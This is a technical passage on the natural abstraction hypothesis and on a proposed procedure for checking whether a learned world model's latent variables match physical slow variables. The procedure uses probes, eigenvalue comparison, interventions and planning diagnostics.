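Chan and colleagues also describe a finite result of Wentworth's that doesn't need a Markov chain. If we remove n variables that carry information about a target one by one, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information, the total loss can't exceed the target's entropy. At least one removal therefore loses no more than that entropy divided by n, which is 0.01 bits for 1,000 variables and a target with 10 bits of entropy. The guarantee is weak because a steady loss of 0.01 bits per removal would also satisfy it, and then no set of variables would stand out.

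The conserved quantity can change slightly at each step. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone cuts two strings to the length of a third, throws the third away, and repeats this with each copy. Every cut has a random error with variance s². But after n rounds, the average length of the remaining strings differs from the original length with a variance of only s²(1 − 1/2^n). The average preserves information about the original length indefinitely because each round adds half as much variance as the one before.

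Lang gave a summary, which he called uncharitable, that reduces the theorem to two facts: the posterior contains whatever a message reveals about the start, which is close to a tautology, and information loss must eventually stop. Neither fact implies that the posterior is small. Chan and colleagues point out that the theorem holds even for chains that preserve everything, and that Wentworth has nonetheless cited it in support of low-dimensional summaries.

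I think the objection succeeds against the theorem but leaves the hypothesis standing, because the smallness can come from physics instead.

In a box of gas, collisions amplify the slightest uncertainty about the molecules until only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume still help a forecast. This is good evidence about gases, but someone would have to show separately that noise makes nearly all but a few variables useless for forecasting forests or economies.

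The theorem also requires each M_n to include everything that could carry the message. If a player who misheard can ask again, M_n must also include the previous player's memory. Without that memory, information can seem to vanish and return, as it does with variables that are not closed.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replace the endless chain with two observables, X1 and X2, which could be a system's state now and its state at the forecast horizon. Two learners make the same predictions about both but may use different latents. A latent L is natural if it meets two conditions:

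- **Mediation.** X1 and X2 are independent once L is known.
- **Redundancy.** X1 alone is enough to determine L, and so is X2 alone.

Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in two distant chunks are nearly independent.

If one learner's latent L is natural, it is a function of any latent B with which the other learner achieves mediation. Suppose L is a function of X1. Once B is known, X2 reveals nothing more about X1, and so nothing more about L. Writing H for the average number of bits still missing,

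H(L | B) = H(L | B, X2) ≤ H(L | X2),

and redundancy makes the last quantity zero or small. Only natural latents offer this guarantee. The other learner could simply use X1 as its latent, or X2, since either one achieves mediation trivially. A latent that is a function of every possible B must therefore be a function of each observable, which is the redundancy condition.

Unlike the Telephone Theorem, this result has finite error bounds. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is unknown, with all values equally likely. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. Their general bound is that knowing the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side, and tracking the errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

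They expect natural latents wherever a Markov chain has well-separated time scales. If the chain runs long enough to scramble the fast part of the state but not to change the slow part, the slow part is approximately a natural latent between the first and last states. But the slow part has to be very well conserved. If a particle has a 1 per cent chance of having changed wells by the last state, that state leaves 0.08 bits missing out of the one bit that identifies the starting well. With a 10 per cent chance, 0.47 bits are missing and the guarantee is of little use.

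The later values of a gradually drifting variable are less informative about its earlier values than its autocorrelation suggests. In the reversible running example with e = 0.01, the slow coordinate has an autocorrelation of 0.95 over 0.1 time units, yet its later value leaves about 0.32 bits of uncertainty about whether it started above or below its average. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that some systems have no natural latent, not even an approximate one.

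The learners must also agree on how to divide the world into X1 and X2. Suppose the positions of two particles are Gaussian, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. Each position gives 1.2 bits of information about the other, but their average and their difference give no information about each other. A learner that divides the world into the two positions will therefore find redundant information that a learner using the average and difference won't. Wentworth replies that physics is local, so nearby patches of space and time provide a preferred division. The problem is milder for forecasting, where the obvious division is between now and later.

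Even when a function that translates one learner's variables into another's is guaranteed to exist, it may be hard to compute. An encrypted file, for example, contains the same information as the original but is useless to a reader without the key. An engineer who wants to set a limit on a reactor's temperature needs a translation that can be computed in practice. Chan and colleagues list the neglect of how information is encoded among the main gaps in this work.

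### How much depends on the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural* (Harwood, 2024) covers much the same ground as an earlier essay by Martín Soto, which argues that abstractions depend on the observer. In 2026, critics applied this objection to thermodynamics, the hypothesis's best case. Entropy counts the microscopic states compatible with what an observer measures. But positions and velocities are continuous, so the observer has to divide them into cells before counting, and the laws of motion don't determine which cells to use. In an isolated classical system, the entropy of the exact probability distribution never changes, and entropy grows only when the observer uses a less detailed description.

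Part of this objection has a good answer. For a fixed number of particles, changing the size of every cell by the same factor adds the same constant to every entropy, so entropy differences don't change. The energy of an isolated gas is also conserved however anyone divides its states.

The objection is stronger for variables that are only nearly conserved, because the observer's horizon, instruments and possible actions determine which of them it must track. So the hypothesis can reasonably predict agreement only between learners that share all three.

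The critics also suggest that the similarities between neural networks might reflect shared data more than any structure that every learner would find. Most of these networks learn from photographs and text that people made, at human scales and with human instruments.

### The smallest predictive model

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) reach a stronger uniqueness result while working on a different problem, how to build simulated worlds for testing AI agents before release. An agent knows its world only through an interface, the statistical relationship between its actions and what it then observes. Many world models produce the same interface, so testers can choose the one that best suits their purpose.

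Merging states that behave identically shrinks a world model, but different starting models can lead to different final models, none of which need be the smallest possible. Allowing negative "probabilities" can shrink the model further, but nobody can sample a history from the result, and its states are hard to interpret. Rosas and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability.

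If a model's memory contains only information from the past, as it must for any agent that forecasts in real time, merging its equivalent states always leads to the same model, up to relabelling. This model, the ε-transducer, groups all histories that give the same forecasts for every possible sequence of future actions, so it extends the causal states described earlier to systems with actions. The beliefs of any optimal predictor reduce to it. Rosas and colleagues add that the ε-transducer generalises a geometric pattern of beliefs that Shai and colleagues found inside transformers.

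This theorem is the best theoretical support for the claim about learners, but it assumes perfect prediction at every horizon. An ε-transducer for the running example would have to track y as well as x, even with e = 0.01. An ε-transducer can also be larger than the world it describes. The observer who sees only A or B needs infinitely many causal states to forecast a system with three states. A real network has limited memory and makes errors, and the theorem doesn't determine which distinctions the network will drop first. Rosas and colleagues leave approximate models to future work.

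### What a measurement could refute

Unlike the theorems, the hypothesis can be tested by experiment. If it is right, variables beyond the first few should add little information about the distant future. In an early test, Wentworth simulated random linear networks and found that two distant regions, each with 110 nodes, shared only about three to ten dimensions. A realistic system in which every added variable kept improving long-range forecasts would count against the hypothesis.

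Few such tests exist. According to a progress report that Chan and colleagues quote, by the end of 2022 Wentworth had tried and basically failed to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A related attempt on an image-generating network had gone well, but he had not written up either one. The overview *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

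Chan and colleagues sketch an experiment on handwritten digits. They would train a model of the images, then repeatedly redraw one pixel at a time, conditioned on all the others. If the hypothesis and its formal definition are both right, the digit and perhaps the handwriting style should survive many rounds while incidental details disappear. If a seven gradually turned into a three, something would be wrong with the hypothesis, the definition or the trained model.

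A fair test of the claim about learners needs networks that forecast equally well at the same horizon, because neither theorem constrains a network that forecasts badly. The Pong encoders that lost the ball are therefore weak evidence against the claim. The networks should differ in architecture and training objective, and some should learn from different instruments, such as cameras and force sensors, to separate the effect of the world from the effect of shared data. If the hypothesis is right, a simple map will translate the well-conserved variables of one network into those of another. The hypothesis would fail if two equally good forecasters of the same system repeatedly needed a complicated map, or if one of them lacked such a variable altogether. The experimenters would have to say beforehand which learners count and how simple the map must be, since the phrase "a wide variety" leaves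 room to dismiss almost any counterexample.

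## Checking a model's variables against the physical ones

An engineer who wants to limit a reactor's temperature through a world model needs to know whether the latent contains the temperature, whether the model gets its speed of change right, and whether the forecasts depend on it. Six steps can settle this:

1. Build a reference list of slow variables from equations or recordings.
2. Measure how well the observations alone reveal each one.
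3. Compare the latent with the list, allowing for any invertible change of coordinates.
4. Compare the timescales of the learned dynamics with the true ones.
5. Change a slow variable and see whether the forecasts follow.
6. Repeat the tests under new conditions and actions.

The individual steps come from published work. The combined procedure is this reference's own synthesis and is untested as a whole.

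### The list and the sensors

The list of physical variables should give each variable's decay time and apply to one forecast horizon. For the reversible running example with e = 0.01, the only entry is x + 0.01y, with a decay time of 2.01. The analyst can derive the variables from equations, in which case they may hold under conditions nobody has recorded, or from recordings, which include effects that the equations leave out. In both cases, the analyst should finish the list before looking at the latent, because otherwise the comparison becomes circular. If the list fails the closure tests, a later mismatch may be due to the list rather than the model.

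The next step is to train a separate network to estimate each listed variable from the observations and actions that the world model receives, as the PokeWorld study did. The main choice is how much history to give this network. Suppose an object's mass has variance 1, and each observation measures it with independent noise of variance 1. One observation explains half the variance in mass, and ten together explain 91 per cent. A low score may mean that the sensors miss the variable, the history is too short or the network is too weak. Until the analyst knows which, the fact that a variable is missing from the latent is not evidence that the world model is faulty.

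A related check compares the model's internal activations with its inputs. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) studied a 7-billion-parameter robot model that outputs actions. They trained probes to predict how its encoding of the scene would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. Probes that could use internal activations beat probes on the input encodings in every comparison. But the activations may also contain the action the robot is about to take, which alone would help predict the change. The result is therefore weak evidence that the network models how the world responds.

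### Reading the latent

A latent can hold the right variables in unfamiliar coordinates. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, use conjugacy as the criterion for a match. Let f be the rule that advances the true variables s, and h the model's rule. The two systems are conjugate if an invertible map φ satisfies

φ(f(s)) = h(φ(s)).

Advancing the variables and then translating them gives the same result as translating them first and then advancing them. If the latent contains more than the listed variables, only some function of it needs to match.

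Nobody knows φ in advance, so the analyst trains probes both from the latent variables to the listed physical variables and from the physical variables to the latent ones. One direction is not enough. For example, Zhang and colleagues note that a pendulum can be described by its angle and angular velocity or by its kinetic and potential energies. A probe can compute the energies from the angle and angular velocity but can't do the reverse, because the energies don't determine which side the pendulum is on or which way it is moving.

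*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves when a linear probe is enough. LeJEPA trains an encoder to keep related latents close together while SIGReg keeps their distribution Gaussian. If the world's variables are independent, Gaussian and share one autocorrelation ρ, the best encoder recovers them up to a rotation or reflection. A linear function of such a variable has autocorrelation ρ and a quadratic one only ρ², so any nonlinearity in the encoder raises the loss. Among worlds with independent variables and additive noise, only the Gaussian gives this guarantee. The penalty on nonlinearity is small for slow variables, because at ρ = 0.99 a quadratic function still has an autocorrelation of about 0.98. Real systems mix fast and slow variables, many of them non-Gaussian, so nonlinear probes are the safer choice.

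Slow variables make it easy to overrate a probe. In the running example, 1,000 steps of 0.1 time units contain only about 25 independent values of the slow variable, so a linear probe on 192 latent coordinates can fit them perfectly. Splitting the frames at random doesn't reveal the problem, because each test frame has near-identical neighbours in the training set. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore kept whole episodes together when they split their data.

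The analyst must also decide whether to give the probe one latent or several, because a probe given two can compute a velocity that neither contains. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) tested single latents and pairs from a JEPA for robots. Probes did not reliably recover all the robot's state variables from single latents, and they recovered changes of state only partially from pairs.

Canonical correlation analysis compares the latent with the whole list at once. It finds the weighted sum of latent coordinates and the weighted sum of listed variables that are most highly correlated, then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. (VAMP does the same calculation with functions of the present state and functions of the future state.) An invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't change the correlations. To detect curved relations, the analyst can add nonlinear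 functions of the latent.

Canonical correlation analysis can expose gaps that probing each variable separately can miss. Suppose two listed variables have a correlation of 0.9 and the latent holds only one of them. Separate probes explain 100 and 81 per cent of their variances, so the latent appears to hold both. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, which shows that one is missing. If that variable can be recovered from the sensor data, the encoder has dropped it.

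### Comparing timescales

We can compare eigenvalues without knowing φ. If a latent z evolves linearly by a matrix A, then the latent Mz evolves by MAM⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. *On Matching, and Even Rectifying, Dynamical Systems through Koopman Operator Eigenfunctions* (2017) uses the same property to match nonlinear systems.

The analyst needs two sets of eigenvalues from the model. The first comes from regressing the next encoded latent on the present one, and gives the timescales the encoder has preserved. The second comes from regressing the model's predicted latent on the present one, and gives the timescales of the learned rule. If a slow eigenvalue is missing from the first set, the encoder has lost the variable. If it is wrong only in the second, the error is in the learned rule. In systems with actions, both regressions must include them.

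Suppose the encoder in the running example is perfect but the learned rule has a slow eigenvalue of 0.90 at a lag of 0.1:

| | True dynamics | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow eigenvalue | 0.9515 | 0.90 |
| Implied timescale | 2.01 | 0.95 |
| One-step mean square error, for variance 1 | 0.0946 | 0.0973 |
| Signal left after 2 time units | 37% | 12% |

The model's eigenvalue is about 5 per cent too low. This raises the one-step error by less than 3 per cent, because most of that error comes from random kicks that no model can predict. But after 20 steps the model retains only a third of the signal it should.

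With a recording of 1,000 steps, the estimate of the true eigenvalue has a standard error of about 0.01, which puts the true timescale between roughly 1.7 and 2.5. The model's timescale of 0.95 is well outside this range. Repeating the comparison at several lags, as in the lag test, guards against measurement noise.

In a real audit, an eigenvalue of 0.90 could also occur because the latent holds the slow variable's size but not its sign. A quadratic function of the slow variable has an eigenvalue of 0.9515² ≈ 0.905, which is almost the same. A probe for the sign would show whether this is the cause.

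*Understanding Latent-Dimension Scaling in Dynamical-System Learning through Spectral Reliability* (2026) reports that with large latents, spurious eigenvalues can appear even as one-step error falls. It checks each candidate eigenfunction ψ and its eigenvalue λ by computing a relative residual, the size of Kψ − λψ divided by the size of ψ, which is zero for a true eigenfunction.

Comparing whole matrices is less reliable than comparing eigenvalues. Dynamical Similarity Analysis, a popular method in neuroscience, tries to match one system's Koopman matrix to another's using rotations and reflections. Godara and colleagues show that such a match is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy. For example, measuring y in units ten times smaller leaves the running example's system the same but raises the sum of its matrix's squared entries from 1.1 to 23.5. Rotations and reflections can't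 change that sum, so they can't match the two matrices exactly. Godara and colleagues propose an alternative that searches only over genuine changes of coordinates. It worked on simple one-variable maps, but they always included the correct change of coordinates among the candidates.

Matching eigenvalues don't prove a match either, because two unrelated variables can decay at the same rate. For chaotic systems, one can compare Lyapunov exponents, the rates at which nearby trajectories separate or converge, but this has the same limitation. Williams, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states*, trained a model on 25 of the 128 values that describe a chaotic wave equation. Its latent state was at most 14 per cent as large as the full state, yet its learned dynamics reproduced the leading exponents. They call such agreement necessary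 but not sufficient for a smooth invertible map between the two systems. Comparing exponents is still a stricter test than short-term accuracy, since a model can follow one trajectory for a while yet have quite different long-run behaviour.

### Changing a variable

To find out whether a model's forecasts use a variable, the analyst prepares pairs of starting states that differ only in that variable and encodes both. The slope ratio from the PokeWorld experiments is the difference between the two forecasts divided by the difference between the true outcomes, and it should be 1. A negative ratio means the model predicts the effect in the wrong direction.

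The test should use the prediction horizon that matters, because the ratio can change with the horizon. For the faulty rule in the table, it falls from 0.95 after one step to 0.33 after 20.

When nobody can prepare such pairs, the analyst can edit the latent directly. But the edited latent may be one that no observation would produce, or the network may hold other copies of the variable. For a sequence model without an explicit state, the inductive bias probe may work instead.

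It also helps to check the forecast in physical units. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied their probes to predicted latents and compared the results with the true states. The score from this comparison had a rank correlation of 0.81 with latent rollout consistency across models and tasks.

### New conditions and actions

A model may pass every test on passive recordings and still fail once someone intervenes in the system. Suppose an operator holds y at zero in the running example. Then x decays at rate 1 instead of about 0.5, and the correct eigenvalue at a lag of 0.1 drops to 0.905. A model that had learned 0.9515 would forecast that x keeps 37 per cent of its value after two time units, when x actually keeps 14 per cent.

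The analyst should therefore choose actions that break relations found in the training data, and rebuild the reference list for each action before concluding that the model is wrong. Changing the time step is an easier test, because it shouldn't affect decay times. Schmidt and colleagues trained a Reacher model at 10 steps per second and ran it at 50. In their example, the reward was 952 at 50 steps per second and 903 at 10.

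### Two tests for models that plan

Two diagnostics from July 2026 aim to predict whether a world model will plan well. Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, compares a five-step rollout with the encoded outcome, as latent rollout consistency does, but on a chosen set F of functions of the latent. For each function, the error is

|value in the predicted latent − value in the encoded outcome| / spread of the true values.

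Vakalis applied this to five sizes of TD-MPC2 on a task in which a simulated cheetah has to run:

| Parameters | Reward earned | Operator error | Reward-prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.3 | 0.91 | 0.042 |
| 5 million | 26.1 | 0.30 | 0.028 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 0.28 | 0.053 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 0.36 | 0.031 |
| 317 million | 0.9 | 2.62 | 0.091 |

The rank correlation with reward earned is −0.90 for operator error and only −0.30 for reward-prediction error. But with only five models, a random ordering would give a correlation at least as strong as −0.90, in either direction, 8 per cent of the time. All five models also performed badly on this task. The largest model earned about 800 to 930 on two other tasks, where its operator error was low.

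Vakalis reports that the reward-prediction error, divided by its spread, also has a correlation of −0.90, so the test's advantage on these models comes mostly from the normalisation. The test is still useful for models that don't predict reward, and F could be the list of slow variables, read by probes. Its short horizon is a weakness. In the running example, the faulty rule would raise the five-step error by less than 5 per cent.

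*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much worse than the best plan a planner's choice can be. Let g be the largest gap between predicted and true cost over all the plans the planner considers. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Since each plan's predicted cost is within g of its true cost, the chosen plan's true cost is at most 2g higher than the best plan's. Average error on recorded data doesn't limit g, because plans can lead to states absent from the recordings.

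They then ask how one-step errors grow in a rollout. For a latent with a linear rule A, the error after H steps is at most the largest one-step error times

‖I‖ + ‖A‖ + ‖A²‖ + ... + ‖A^(H−1)‖.

Eigenvalues alone don't determine this sum. For example, both eigenvalues of A = (0.9, 5; 0, 0.9) are 0.9, but an error of 0.01 in the second coordinate produces an error of 0.19 in the first after nine steps, before both decay. The eigenvalues are also sensitive to small changes in A. Changing the lower-left entry from 0 to 0.001 raises one of them to 0.971, which lengthens the implied timescale from 9 steps to 34. The pseudospectrum is the set of all eigenvalues that A can acquire through changes up to a given size. Anyone comparing timescales should compute it, or at least perturb the matrix by its sampling error, before concluding that the timescales don't match.

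The theory also implies that slow coordinates can accumulate the most error. If a single coordinate keeps a fraction a of its value at each step, its accumulated error is at most 1/(1 − a) times the one-step error. That is 20 times for a = 0.95 and twice for a = 0.5. These are upper limits, so they don't show that slow coordinates always drift more.

The experiments support the warning about average error better than they support the pseudospectrum. Three identically trained models on PushT had similar validation losses, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78 to 92 per cent. Across all runs, the rank correlation with success was 0.02 for validation loss and 0.62 for a score based on states the planner could reach. However, choosing models by that score worked no better than choosing them by success, and You and colleagues find that the spectral term does not by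 itself determine control performance. With three seeds per setting, the account is useful for locating possible errors but can't yet be used to certify a model.

### Why one test is not enough

A probe score doesn't reliably show whether a model's dynamics are accurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled CartPole's state with an invertible function but left the dynamics exact. Linear probes scored badly, while nonlinear probes scored perfectly. When the researchers instead corrupted only the encoder, decoding and reward could stay high even as rollout consistency fell sharply.

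Collapsed or nearly empty latents cause the opposite problem, because they are easy to predict. To catch them, Schmidt and colleagues add a retrieval test, in which the predicted latent must be closer to the true future than to 512 others. One contrastive model of Reacher, trained on single steps, had a rollout consistency of 90 per cent after one second but identified the right future only 16 per cent of the time. Agreement between training runs is not a sufficient check either. An affine map turned one LeWorldModel run's latents into another's with an average R² of 99.5 per cent, although the model's rollout consistency after one second was zero.

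Published studies cover different parts of the procedure. Tan and colleagues come closest to covering all of it. In PokeWorld, they checked the sensors, probed for known constants and tested whether forecasts used those constants, but they did not compare eigenvalues. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider probed the latents, tested rollouts and compared models trained on simulator states with those trained on images. Williams and colleagues compared Lyapunov exponents, and *Deep Spectral Learning of Embedded Latent Transfer Operators for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2026) compared learned eigenvalues with a reference spectrum, but neither comparison shows what happens when someone changes a slow variable.

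### When the model and the list disagree

A mismatch between the model's latent variables and the list of physical variables can mean that the model is wrong, that the list is wrong, or that the model has found a better variable. To tell these apart, the analyst can train three forecasters of the quantity of interest, one on the latent variables, one on the listed variables and one on both, and compare their accuracy on withheld data.

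- If adding the list to the latent improves the forecast, the latent lacks something useful.
- If adding the latent to the list improves it, the list is incomplete.
- If each alone does as well as both together, the two differ only in coordinates or in details that don't matter for this forecast.

These forecasters test the variables, so a faulty transition rule will show up only in the timescales and the rollouts.

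A model's variable can look like an error when it predicts better than the physical variable on the list. In the reversible version of the running example with e = 1, suppose the list contains x and the latent holds x + 1.41y. At horizons beyond about half a time unit, the latent forecasts x better than x itself does. Three time units ahead, it explains 14.7 per cent of the variance in x, against 12.6 per cent for x alone, and adding x to the latent gains almost nothing. Yet a probe on the latent explains only 85 per cent of the variance in the present value of x, which could be mistaken for a flaw in the model. The right response is to correct the list, although an engineer who has to keep x below a limit would still need to measure its present value separately.

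### What a match leaves open

If all six steps succeed, the model tracks the listed variables and uses them correctly under the conditions tested. An engineer can then state a temperature limit in terms of the latent and check forecasts against it. Passing these steps doesn't show that the model values what people value. A planner with an accurate model of a reactor's temperature can use it to keep the reactor cool or to overheat it, depending on its goal. In many JEPA planners, the user supplies that goal as an image, so even a perfect match between the latent and the physical variables gives no information about the goal.
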